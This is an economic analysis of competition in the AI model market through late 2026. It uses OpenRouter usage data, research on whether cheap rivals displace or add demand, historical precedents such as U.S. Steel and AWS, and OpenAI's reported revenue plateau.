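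In late 2025, OpenRouter handled far fewer tokens than the big developers' own APIs. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October, according to OpenAI (2025), and Google's handled 7 billion. OpenRouter handled under half a billion a minute in early November, less than 4% of the two combined. Some of its requests went to those same APIs, so the counts overlap.

OpenRouter has since grown much faster than Google's APIs. The Google figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The OpenRouter figures are weekly totals converted to per-minute rates. Google published its autumn figures in late October, so the dates match only roughly.

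| | OpenRouter, tokens per minute | Google's APIs, tokens per minute | OpenRouter relative to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 0.46 billion | 7 billion | 7% |
| July 2026 | 5.7 billion | 22 billion | 26% |
| Autumn 2026 | 18 billion | 32 billion | 56% |

Over the year, OpenRouter's volume rose 39-fold, while Google's rose less than fivefold. If Google's APIs grew about as fast as the rest of the market, OpenRouter's coverage rose more than eightfold. That assumption is rough, but coverage probably changed a lot, which makes trends in OpenRouter's shares hard to interpret. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 31% to 78%, both because existing customers changed models and because new customers arrived with different habits. If a company that already used DeepSeek through another host moved to OpenRouter, the open-weight share there would rise even though the company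 hadn't changed models.

An analyst could separate the two effects by tracking only the customers who were already using OpenRouter at the start of the year. If their open-weight share also rose from 31% to nearly 78%, new arrivals would explain little of the change. OpenRouter has the records for this comparison, but outsiders generally don't.

A related problem is that a share calculated over OpenRouter's whole latest year mostly reflects the autumn, because nearly half of that year's tokens came in its last eight full weeks.

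OpenRouter handles a much smaller share of spending than its token counts suggest. The research firm Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter had annualised revenue of $140 million in July 2026 and charged a fee of about 5%. If all its revenue came from that fee, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through the platform. OpenRouter's own figures of 250 trillion tokens a week at $0.14 per million give a lower total of $1.8 billion a year, and even that is too high if some of those tokens were free. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. By either estimate, spending through OpenRouter was less than 3% of that.

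## Finding out whether rivals took customers or added them

A rival's sales can be displacement (sales the developer would otherwise have made) or expansion (sales nobody would have made without the rival). Either can produce the same fall in the developer's market share.

In the invented market of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Alder's share fell from 50% to 40% while its revenue rose to $80 million. Suppose all $50 million of Cedar's growth came from launching a new model. If the buyers would otherwise have paid Alder the same amount, Alder would have earned $130 million without the launch. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, Alder would still have earned $80 million, but its share would have been 53% of a $150 million market. In that case, the launch lowered Alder's share by 13 points without reducing its revenue.

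Both companies' accounts look the same either way. The answer depends on what would have happened without the launch, so an analyst has to estimate it. Economists do this with the diversion ratio, the fraction of a product's sales that would go to a particular competitor if the product disappeared. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, offered some of the first evidence on diversion between AI models. With a diversion ratio measured in tokens:

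developer's lost revenue = rival's tokens × diversion ratio × developer's price

The formula uses the developer's price because the customer would have paid that price. The developer can therefore lose far more revenue to a cheaper rival than the rival earns.

### What each predicts

| | If the rival mainly displaces sales | If the rival mainly adds demand |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | Spend less with the developer than similar customers who can't use the rival | Spend about as much with the developer as they would have anyway |
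| The rival's buyers | Mostly the developer's customers, moving old work | First-time buyers, or old customers with new work |
| Developer's prices | Under pressure, with discounts for customers likely to leave | Little affected |
| Developer's revenue | Below what it would have been, and likely to fall if the market slows | Close to what it would have been |

Rising revenue from existing customers doesn't rule out that rivals are taking business from the developer. Those customers can move some of their work to rivals and still spend more with the developer every month if their total need for AI grows fast enough.

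Prices are the least reliable sign of whether rivals took customers or added them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a closed-weight model on OpenRouter changed in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. A closed-weight developer under pressure usually releases a better model at a similar price and leaves the old model's price unchanged. List prices can therefore stay steady while rivals take many of a developer's customers, and they don't include discounts in private contracts.

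### Closed-weight rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for many of the same costly tasks, above all programming, so when one gains on another, a reasonable first guess is that it took the other's customers. A leading model version loses most of its share of OpenRouter within a year. Zhang and colleagues found that newer versions from other developers, including open-weight ones, took about four fifths of that lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one developer. Turnover was fastest in programming, where a version's share halved in nine weeks, compared with 29 weeks in role-play.

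These figures divide up lost share, not lost sales. The method takes each week's total traffic as given, so it can't distinguish a rival that took existing work from one that added to the total.

Demirer and colleagues plotted the use of popular models for 20 days before and after a release to see whether the new model took usage from existing models or added to it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped almost one for one, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed, so Anthropic had mostly displaced its own model. Grok Code Fast 1, a closed-weight coding model that xAI released that August, gained a very large share within a week, yet Claude 4 Sonnet's usage stayed on its earlier trend. They concluded that Grok had expanded the market. Grok was also free on the coding app Roo Code, which suggests that closed-weight rivals,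 too, can open up cheap, high-volume work if their price is low enough.

That conclusion needs some caution. Fradkin, who used the same approach in earlier case studies, pointed out that it assumes a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. A free model could easily do either. Some of the new users may have been paying Anthropic directly, in which case the growth on OpenRouter came partly from displacing Anthropic's direct sales.

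Twenty days is also a short time, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the eventual move to a new model happens within three weeks, and about two thirds within two months. But a longer window would also take in other launches, because comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks. An existing version's revenue share was typically 23% lower in the four weeks after such a release than in the four weeks before, and it was still 21% lower in the few periods without a comparable release. A fall in share after a particular launch is therefore very weak evidence that the launch caused it.

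### Open-weight rivals

Open-weight models were at first used for different work from closed-weight ones. *State of AI*, which covers 100 trillion tokens, found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Claude in 2025. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek. Few people would pay Claude's prices for hours of role-play, so much of DeepSeek's traffic was probably new use rather than use taken from Claude. A commentary in the newsletter Interconnects makes a similar distinction between closed-weight models that earn money from the most valuable knowledge work and open-weight models that spread more slowly through the rest of the economy.

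The division was never complete and has weakened. Programming already made up 40% to 60% of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025, and by November 2026 three Chinese developers of open-weight models received a third of programming spending on OpenRouter. A customer who first tries a cheap model on a new task may later move existing tasks to it too.

Open-weight models could seriously reduce closed-weight revenue even if 90% of open-weight use was new. In the week of November 23, 2026, open-weight models processed about 195 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, at roughly $0.05 per million. If a tenth of those tokens would otherwise have gone to closed-weight models at $0.47 per million, closed-weight developers and their partners lost about $9 million that week. That is nearly as much as customers spent on open-weight models, and about a third of what they spent on closed-weight ones.

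### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared two Chinese releases that came close to the best models of their time. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cost about a twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's closest equivalent, a gap that could plausibly create new uses. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $3 per million tokens read, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 writes so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on the OpenAI model. It also ran at about half the speed. Kimi K3 therefore looked more like another supplier for work that customers were already paying for.

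Taboga then compared share prices in the few days when markets seemed to react. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times, but the losses fell on different companies. After R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia lost 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%. Futures contracts tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't yet listed, fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

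Investors may have expected Kimi K3 to displace other Chinese models more than American ones. But these are raw price changes over a few days that also included company earnings reports and, in 2026, a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga treats them as descriptive, not as estimates of the releases' effects. They also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what customers did.

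The usage figures cover a longer period. Taboga estimated weekly tokens on OpenRouter for the closed-weight models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models | The four developers' closed-weight models | All other models | The four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
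| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

The dates make it hard to attribute the fall simply to either release. The four developers' share fell by only two points in the year after R1 came out. Nearly all of the drop came in the first half of 2026, and Kimi K3 was released just four days before the last week of data began.

Usage of the four developers' models rose 39-fold, so their existing business on OpenRouter didn't collapse. Taboga takes this, along with the rise in Nvidia's quarterly revenue from $44 billion to $82 billion over a year, as a sign that cheaper models increased total AI use. That is very likely right, but cheaper models may also have taken usage that would otherwise have gone to the four developers. If the four had kept a 62% share of the July total, they would have processed about 36 trillion tokens that week instead of 13 trillion.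 Whether they lost those 23 trillion tokens depends on how much of the July total would have existed without cheap models.

These figures measure tokens, not revenue. The four developers' revenue on OpenRouter would have risen 39-fold only if their average price per token had stayed the same.

### What holds customers in place

Taboga argues that incumbents keep several kinds of protection when a rival publishes the weights of a good model. One is bundling, since most customers buy a whole service and the weights replace only part of it. Another is the work of switching. A company that uses Claude Code or Codex has connected the tool to its code, set permissions, and written prompts and tests to suit one model. A third is trust, which matters most to banks, hospitals and governments because they need audits, control over where their data are stored, and a supplier they can hold liable.

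How much a switching cost protects the developer depends on the size of the customer's bill:

time to recover the cost = one-off cost of switching ÷ saving per month

If switching takes $150,000 of engineers' time and cuts the bill by 90%, a company that spends $2 million a year recovers the cost in one month. A company that spends $20,000 a year would need more than eight years. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that large buyers can recover the cost within weeks and small ones may never do so. The heaviest users, who bring in much of the revenue, should therefore be the first to switch.

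Taboga cites Lindy, the startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, as a counterexample to the idea that customers are stuck. This is a clear case of displacement, since Lindy was already paying Anthropic for the work. The switch also shrank the market by the amount Lindy saved. If a customer's bill drops from $5 million to $500,000 when it switches, the old supplier loses $5 million, the new one gains $500,000, and the market shrinks by $4.5 million.

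Most displacement is probably less visible. Most customers in Menlo's survey kept their provider, but a customer can do that and still send part of its work elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that the proportion of companies using more than one model on Microsoft's Azure cloud rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most of those companies still did more than 90% of their work with one model, which suggests they were experimenting. And nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so companies using two models usually weren't using two developers.

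### The price premium of 2025

The best-known evidence that customers resist cheaper models is now more than a year old. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed-weight models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, and buyers paid about six times as much per token for them. The open-weight models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed-weight ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. In early 2025, the best open-weight models took 13 weeks to match a new closed-weight leader, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

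Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, repeats the sixfold premium but also gives average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of about eight. The shares of tokens and revenue support the sixfold figure: (95.8 ÷ 4.2) × (20.7 ÷ 79.3) is about 6.

Nagle and Yue also simulated moving customers from closed-weight models to open-weight ones wherever the open-weight model was both cheaper and better on the tests. Average prices fell by more than 70%. Extending the result to the whole market gave a saving of about $24.8 billion a year, which is revenue that closed-weight developers could lose.

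The real exposure was surely smaller. The simulation assumes that only test scores and price matter, and Nagle told Eastwood that the saving leaves out switching costs, which vary greatly between companies. The sixfold difference in average price also doesn't mean that buyers paid six times as much for the same job, because they used the two kinds of model for different work. The study does show that most customers didn't treat the two as interchangeable in mid-2025. By July 2026 many more did, at least for work that uses a lot of tokens, though closed-weight models still receive most of the spending on OpenRouter.

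### Why comparing models doesn't measure total demand

How much demand cheap models add depends on how much more AI people use when prices fall. If total use hardly responds to price, most of the cheap models' tokens must be displacing tokens from other models or coming from growth that would have happened anyway.

The weak response to price in *State of AI* doesn't settle whether rivals took customers or added them, partly because the study compares models of different quality. Even a perfect comparison between models wouldn't distinguish switching from new use. Suppose ten identical models each have a tenth of the market, and one halves its price. It could win every customer and grow tenfold without any increase in the total number of tokens used. If all ten halved their prices together, customers would have no reason to switch, and any growth would have to come from new work.

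| Source | What it compares | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | About 7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open-weight model at different hosting companies | About 11% |

The estimates rise as the products become more alike, as one would expect if customers are switching between them. None of them measures how total demand responds to price. Demirer and colleagues argue that the total response must be well below their own 11%, so a general price cut would reduce total spending in the short run. They add that the response over several years could be much larger, because companies may take a long time to find new uses.

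To measure properly whether rivals took customers or added them, researchers would need most prices to fall at once for a reason unrelated to demand, such as cheaper chips. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's releases around January 2025 as a natural experiment, but other models' list prices hardly changed.

### Following the same customers

A better test follows a fixed group of customers who bought from the developer before the rival's release. An analyst records what each customer spends with every supplier, then compares those who could use the rival with similar customers who couldn't, perhaps because company rules forbade it. The comparison is needed because almost everyone's AI spending is growing.

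In this invented example, the rival charges a fifth of the developer's price:

| Monthly spending | Customers who can use the rival | Customers who can't |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer, before the release | $10 million | $10 million |
| With the developer, six months later | $11 million | $14 million |
| With the rival, six months later | $2 million | $0 |

The first group spends 10% more with the developer than before, so a before-and-after comparison shows no loss. But if the group had grown like the second one, it would be spending $14 million a month, so the developer has lost $3 million a month. The work the rival sold for $2 million would have cost $10 million at the developer's price, so about 30% of that work was taken from the developer and 70% was new.

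Discounts can distort this result. If the developer had cut its price by 10% for the first group only, the work that group bought for $11 million would have cost about $12.2 million at the old price. About $1.2 million of the loss would then come from the discount and $1.8 million from work that moved. The rival may have caused both losses, but only the $1.8 million is displacement.

One way to check is to separate old tasks from new ones. If a company's software has reviewed every code change since 2025 and now does so with the rival's model, that is displacement. A nightly search through all the company's records that began only after the cheap model arrived is probably expansion. Counting completed jobs is better than counting tokens here, because a different model may need many more tokens for the same work.

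The two groups also have to be comparable. Companies that ban Chinese models include many banks and government contractors, whose AI use may grow at a different rate from that of other companies. An analyst should check that both groups were growing at about the same rate before the release. Six months is long enough for most customers to switch, but other rivals will have released models in the meantime, so the result often reflects the combined effect of several rival models.

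### What public data can show

The closest public evidence to this test covers applications, not customers. Zhang and colleagues used archived OpenRouter pages to track which models 277 applications used between April 2025 and November 2026. Within a typical application, a leading model version's share of tokens fell by about 5% a week. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so the decline came from existing applications changing models rather than from new applications with different habits.

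That makes displacement more plausible but doesn't prove it. A version's share inside an application can fall because the application added new work on a cheap model and kept the old work on the same version. The replacement may also come from the same developer. A coding tool counts as one application even if thousands of companies use it.

*State of AI* grouped users by the month they first used a model and tracked whether they kept using it. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, which is unusually high. But the report counted users who switched to a newer Claude model as lost, even though Anthropic had kept them as customers.

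The companies that hold better records each see a different part:

| Who holds the records | What they can follow | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Each customer's spending, discounts and usage | What the customer spends with rivals |
| A marketplace such as OpenRouter | One customer's use of many developers' models | Direct contracts and private use |
| A payments company such as Ramp | One company's payments to many suppliers | Which tasks the money paid for |

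Ramp could already publish a useful part of the test by reporting whether companies that started paying a rival then spent less with OpenAI or Anthropic than similar companies that didn't. Ramp would still have to account for companies choosing when to try a rival, often because their needs are changing.

A marketplace could avoid that problem. Demirer and colleagues note that the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen users access to a new model and withhold it from others. OpenRouter could do this by opening a rival's new model to a random half of its customers a few months early. The difference in what the two halves then spent on a developer's models would show how much spending the new model displaced on that platform. It would not include any work that customers in the waiting half took directly to the rival.

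## Judging how long revenue can keep rising

The break-even rule compares two dates. A forecast needs two rates instead: how fast the developer is losing share and how fast the market is growing. If a developer loses a fraction d of its share each year and the market grows at a rate g, each year's revenue is the previous year's multiplied by (1 − d) × (1 + g). Revenue therefore rises only if:

g > d ÷ (1 − d)

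A developer that loses a fifth of its share every year needs the market to grow by more than 25% a year (0.2 ÷ 0.8) for its revenue to keep rising. One that loses half its share every year needs the market to more than double annually.

In this invented example, a developer starts with 40% of a $100 billion market and loses a fifth of its share each year, while market growth slows from 100% to 10%.

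| Year | Market growth | Market | Share | Revenue | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $100 billion | 40.0% | $40.0 billion | |
| 1 | 100% | $200 billion | 32.0% | $64.0 billion | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | $320 billion | 25.6% | $81.9 billion | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | $448 billion | 20.5% | $91.8 billion | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | $538 billion | 16.4% | $88.1 billion | −4% |
| 5 | 10% | $591 billion | 13.1% | $77.5 billion | −12% |

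Revenue peaks in year 3 and falls in year 4, although the market is still growing by 20%. The fall is due entirely to slower market growth, because the developer does no worse against its rivals in year 4 than in year 1, when its revenue grows 60%.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that share keeps falling by the same fraction. In year 1, the developer captured 24% of the market's growth. If it kept capturing 24%, its revenue would rise for as long as the market grew and would reach $158 billion in year 5, about twice the figure in the table. Both forecasts fit year 1 equally well, but in year 2 the developer in the table captures only 15% of the growth, so an analyst who tracks marginal share can distinguish between the forecasts before revenue peaks.

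The better assumption depends on how customers behave. A steady marginal share suits a developer whose old customers stay while much of the new demand goes elsewhere. If customers keep reconsidering what they already buy, a constant fractional loss fits better. The AI market has some of both, but many business customers pay by usage and can leave with little notice, so assuming that existing sales are safe would be rash.

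### Why leaders lose share

*Why "Dominant Firms" Decline* (Worcester, 1957) is an early study of how leading firms lose market share. A price that earns the leader a good profit can also be profitable for smaller rivals, so they expand and new ones enter.

Early work mostly gave the leader two options, according to Caputo (2012), in *A Dynamic Limit Pricing Model of the Firm*. It could charge the price that made the most profit immediately and let its share decline, or charge a price low enough to keep every rival out, called the limit price. Gaskins (1971), in *Dynamic limit pricing*, let the leader choose a path between the two. In his model, rivals' sales grow in proportion to how far the leader's price exceeds the limit price:

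yearly growth in rivals' sales = k × (leader's price − limit price)

The constant k measures how quickly rivals respond. Suppose serving a million tokens costs rivals $4 and the leader $2. For every dollar the leader charges above $4, rivals add 10 trillion tokens a year to their sales. At $10, the leader earns $8 per million tokens, but rivals add 60 trillion tokens a year. At $4, rivals add nothing and the leader earns only $2 per million.

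A leader with few rivals does best by starting with a high price and gradually lowering it to the limit price, where the remaining rivals stay but stop growing. Its falling share is then the result of a profitable decision to give up some future share for higher early profits.

Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, object that rivals in Gaskins' model consider only current profits when deciding whether to enter. They keep his other assumptions but let rivals foresee the leader's prices. The leader then drives every rival out by pricing below their costs for a time, though never below its own. In their numerical example, the number of short-sighted rivals grows to about 50, while the number of far-sighted rivals never exceeds 21 and eventually falls to zero.

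That result requires a leader with lower costs than its rivals, unlimited capacity and the ability to commit to future prices. Frontier AI developers probably don't meet these conditions. Scarce computing power limits their capacity, and a rival that hosts an open-weight model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. Gaskins' model, in which the leader gradually loses share, fits AI better. The loss should be faster than usual because new hosts can enter by renting chips, which makes k large, and cheaper open-weight models keep pushing the limit price down.

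Leaders in other industries have usually lost share slowly. *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989) cites a study of 34 leading American companies whose average market share fell from 69% in 1905 to 45% in 1929. At that rate, market growth of about 1.8% a year was enough to keep their sales level. As the theory predicts, companies in industries that were hard to enter kept higher profits, lost share more slowly, or both.

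### U.S. Steel

U.S. Steel was formed in 1901 by a merger of ten companies and had about two thirds of the American market. By the 1930s it had one third. Its sales rose from $423 million in 1902 to $1 billion in 1940 and about $3 billion in 1950, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *United States Steel Corporation*. If its share halved while its sales more than doubled by 1940, the market must have grown nearly fivefold in dollars. That estimate is rough because the shares are of steel production rather than revenue, and some of the growth was inflation.

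Three decades of growth had hidden how much the company's lost share was worth, and the loss became costly when demand collapsed. In 1933, during the Depression, the company sold $288 million of steel, about a third less than in 1902. If it had still held two thirds of the market, it would have sold roughly $576 million, well above the 1902 level.

McCraw and Reinhardt find the decline consistent with the theory, but they don't think U.S. Steel was only maximising its long-run profit. They also blame weak organisation, fear of antitrust action and the chairman Elbert Gary's attachment to stable prices. U.S. Steel held its prices steady, and competitors undercut them and grew. Gary told government investigators in 1911 that the heads of his subsidiaries had complained about the pricing policy. He also said that the company had started with too large a share of the trade in tubes, wire and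 tin plate, and that he meant to let that share shrink.

Its smaller market share helped U.S. Steel in court. The share had dropped from 67% to about 50% by the time the government sued to break up the company in 1911, and Encyclopedia.com's shorter entry, *United States Steel*, lists that drop as one reason the company won. In *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), the government's lawyers argued that the decline hadn't been large enough to curtail the company's power. The U.S. Supreme Court held that U.S. Steel was stronger than any one competitor but not stronger than all of them together, and so was not a monopoly.

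The company's weaker position took decades to show in its prices. In 1955 it had about 30% of the market and set a postwar record for profitability. By 1961 its share was about 25% and its profits were deteriorating, partly because it had invested too heavily for the amount of steel it could sell. In April 1962 it announced a general price increase. President Kennedy protested, and the company withdrew it within a week because, it said, other steelmakers hadn't followed. In 1979 it lost $293 million and closed 13 facilities.

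### Amazon's cloud business

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a more encouraging precedent. Its share of spending on cloud infrastructure fell from a little over 32% in 2021 to just under 30% in the year to September 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Quarterly spending across the whole market rose from $68 billion to $107 billion in the last two years of that period, far more than Amazon needed to offset its loss of share.

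Then both trends sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, AWS revenue rose 37% from a year earlier to $42.2 billion, but the market grew 43% and Amazon's share fell from 30% to 28% (CRN, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter, AWS revenue grew 39%, according to a Russian account of Amazon's results (ServerNews, *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты*, 2026), while the market grew 55% to $168 billion (ServerNews, *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза*, 2026). Amazon lost three points of share over the year, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

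The growth rates confirm that loss. Amazon had 29% of the market a year earlier. Its revenue then grew 39% while the market grew 55%, which reduced its share to 26% (29% × 1.39 ÷ 1.55). Amazon captured about a fifth of the market's growth, so its share will keep falling if that continues. But its revenue was growing faster than it had in years because AI had enlarged the whole market.

Some of Amazon's lost share may reflect a change in which companies count as cloud providers, since Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter. Demand for cloud services built for generative AI was also growing 165% a year in the second quarter, much faster than the rest of the market. If Amazon is weaker in those services, their faster growth could explain part of its decline in share.

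### How AI differs

The two precedents involve much slower losses than OpenAI's.

| Case | Change in share | Share lost per year | Market growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, 1901 to 1911 | 67% to 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Amazon's cloud, 2021 to 2025 | 32% to 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Amazon's cloud, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 29% to 26% | 10% | 12% |
| OpenAI, companies' model spending, 2023 to 2025 | 50% to 27% | 27% | 36% |
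| OpenAI's part of its and Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 70% to 37% | 47% | 89% |

The last row covers only two companies, so it overstates how much OpenAI depends on rapid growth in the whole market. The survey figures in the row above are older but a better guide. Even so, if the market had grown 20% a year, which would be excellent in most industries, Amazon's revenue would have risen easily while OpenAI's fell.

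AI developers lose market share quickly partly because their products age quickly. On OpenRouter, a leading model version loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks. A developer therefore has to keep replacing what it sells, and it can lose a lot of new business after a single disappointing release.

Fast replacement also makes losses easier to reverse. Google's share among four closed-weight developers on OpenRouter rose by 15 percentage points within two weeks of one release. U.S. Steel had no comparable way to win back half its market. OpenAI's rate of loss is likely to jump up and down with each release, so it would be a mistake to extend its recent rate over five years, as the invented example does.

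A recovery in share isn't always good news, however. McCraw and Reinhardt note that British Steel's share of its home market fell from about 70% in 1967 to 48% in 1980, then rose to 59% by 1983. By then the company had cut its workforce from 257,000 to about 80,000.

### OpenAI's plateau

OpenAI may already have reached the point where its lost share cancels out the market's growth. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue run-rate had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months. According to Forlini, that was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which were presumably around $62.5 billion.

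The Journal's unnamed sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised OpenAI's tool for operating a computer. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that customers had not increased their spending. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that both consumers and businesses spent less in October and November than the company expected. Forlini also blames competition, including a well-received Google model, but that model was released in late November, too late to explain much of a two-month stall.

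OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that it saw large opportunities in cybersecurity, and that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The last point doesn't answer the report, because the third quarter ended just before the plateau began. Advertising is growing quickly, but its run-rate after the Cyber Monday sales was $3 billion, and it would need to reach about five times that to close a $12.5 billion gap on its own.

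There are several reasons to treat the plateau cautiously. Forlini, Landymore and Faisal all rely on the same Journal report, so their articles don't independently confirm it. The figures are also rounded. If "roughly $50 billion" meant $48 billion in September and $52 billion in November, revenue was growing at an annual rate of more than 60%. If those two figures were reversed, it was shrinking at an annual rate of nearly 40%. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) describes the September figure as "approaching" $50 billion, which leaves room for some growth. Thanksgiving and holiday shopping may also have distorted the November figure.

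But the reported shortfall against the plan is harder to explain away than the flat trend. Rounding can't account for the gap between $62.5 billion and $50 billion, and OpenAI presumably allowed for the holidays when it set its targets. The company's reported reply didn't dispute the numbers, and Ramp's data for November are consistent with a shortfall.

If OpenAI's revenue was flat, its share was almost certainly falling. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate had reached $81 billion. Under each company's own accounting, OpenAI would have about 38% of the two companies' combined run-rate, down from a little over 40% in September. Parekh gives OpenAI's run-rate as about $70 billion, but that appears to be the older figure that counts partners' sales in full.

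### Does falling share matter while demand grows?

One view is that a falling share matters little in an expanding market. A company that opens a new market starts with nearly all of it, so its share can only fall. Developers pay for chips and staff with revenue. Amazon has increased its cloud revenue for years while losing share. Cutting prices to defend share can even reduce revenue, if usage responds to price as weakly as Zhang and colleagues estimate. Leaving cheap, high-volume work to open-weight models may be more profitable than competing for it, and a smaller share attracts less attention from competition authorities.

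The opposing view is that rising revenue hides the damage from losing market share until later. Rivals' sales pay for their next models, much as U.S. Steel's stable prices helped its competitors expand. Customers with good alternatives can also demand lower prices. And training a frontier model costs about the same however many people use it, so relative size affects profit. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on training. If one has $100 billion in revenue and the other $40 billion, training takes 20% of the first developer's revenue and 50% of the second's. The smaller developer must then spend less on its next model, charge more or accept bigger losses, even if its revenue has never fallen.

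The main disagreement is about timing. Amazon's market was growing 55% a year when Amazon needed about 12% to keep its revenue level, so it could have lost share much faster without losing revenue. The first view fits Amazon well. OpenAI needs far more market growth to keep its revenue level, and its reported plateau came while Anthropic was still growing. The second view fits OpenAI better, although two months of leaked figures can't show whether the plateau will outlast one unpopular model.

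How long revenue can keep rising also depends on why the developer lost share. A composition effect does little to weaken its pricing power, but losing customers to a similar model at a similar price is a more serious problem.

### Revenue against computing commitments

A developer's revenue may keep rising and still be too little to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Parekh puts these commitments at about $750 billion for OpenAI and $895 billion for Anthropic, or roughly 15 and 11 times their annual run-rates. The payments run over many years, and the contracts may be easier to renegotiate than their headline figures suggest. But customers can cut their spending within weeks, long before these contracts end.

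The revenue needed to meet a commitment depends on how much of it is left after other costs:

revenue needed = yearly computing payments ÷ part of revenue available for them

Suppose OpenAI had to pay its $750 billion evenly over ten years and could spend 75% of its revenue on computing. It would need $100 billion of revenue a year, twice its current run-rate. The next table starts from $50 billion of revenue and adds up the yearly shortfalls until revenue reaches $100 billion.

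| Yearly revenue growth | Years in which revenue falls short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | $46 billion |
| 10% | 7 | $134 billion |

Revenue rises every year in both cases, but the slower growth rate nearly triples the amount OpenAI would have to find elsewhere. The real payments probably start lower and rise over time, which would delay the shortfall and make later growth more important.

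OpenAI's finances are already strained. Landymore reports that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than the company had expected, and a source who says it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Blake cites internal projections, first reported by the Financial Times, of about $278 billion in negative cash flow from 2026 through 2030. If $45 billion of that falls in 2026, the other four years average about $58 billion. At that rate, the $130 billion would last a little over two years, and OpenAI would have to raise roughly $100 billion more to cover all four years, even if it met its plan.

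Anthropic is growing faster, but it is exposed to the same risk. Mills points out that Anthropic's reported second-quarter operating profit largely came before many of its computing deals and left out the cost of paying staff in shares. A shortfall at either company would also affect its suppliers. Wheatley warns that shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other technology companies could plunge if OpenAI failed to meet its obligations. The day after the Journal's report, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of the computing provider CoreWeave fell 12%, though Forlini notes that a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive had also upset investors.

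### Warning signs

If a developer's loss of share is going to end its revenue growth, the signs would usually appear in roughly this order:

| Sign | Where to look | OpenAI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal share drops below current share | Revenue of the developer and its market | Clear in the second quarter, not in the third |
| Existing customers stop spending more | Customer records, payment data | Reported for October and November |
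| Discounts spread, or price increases fail | Private contracts | Little public evidence |
| Run-rate flattens while rivals keep growing | Investor documents, leaks | Reported |
| Quarterly revenue growth slows | Company accounts | Not yet visible |
| New funding becomes harder to get, or the developer renegotiates its computing contracts | Funding terms, suppliers' filings | Lower valuation target, slow funding round |
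| Revenue falls | Company accounts | Not reported |

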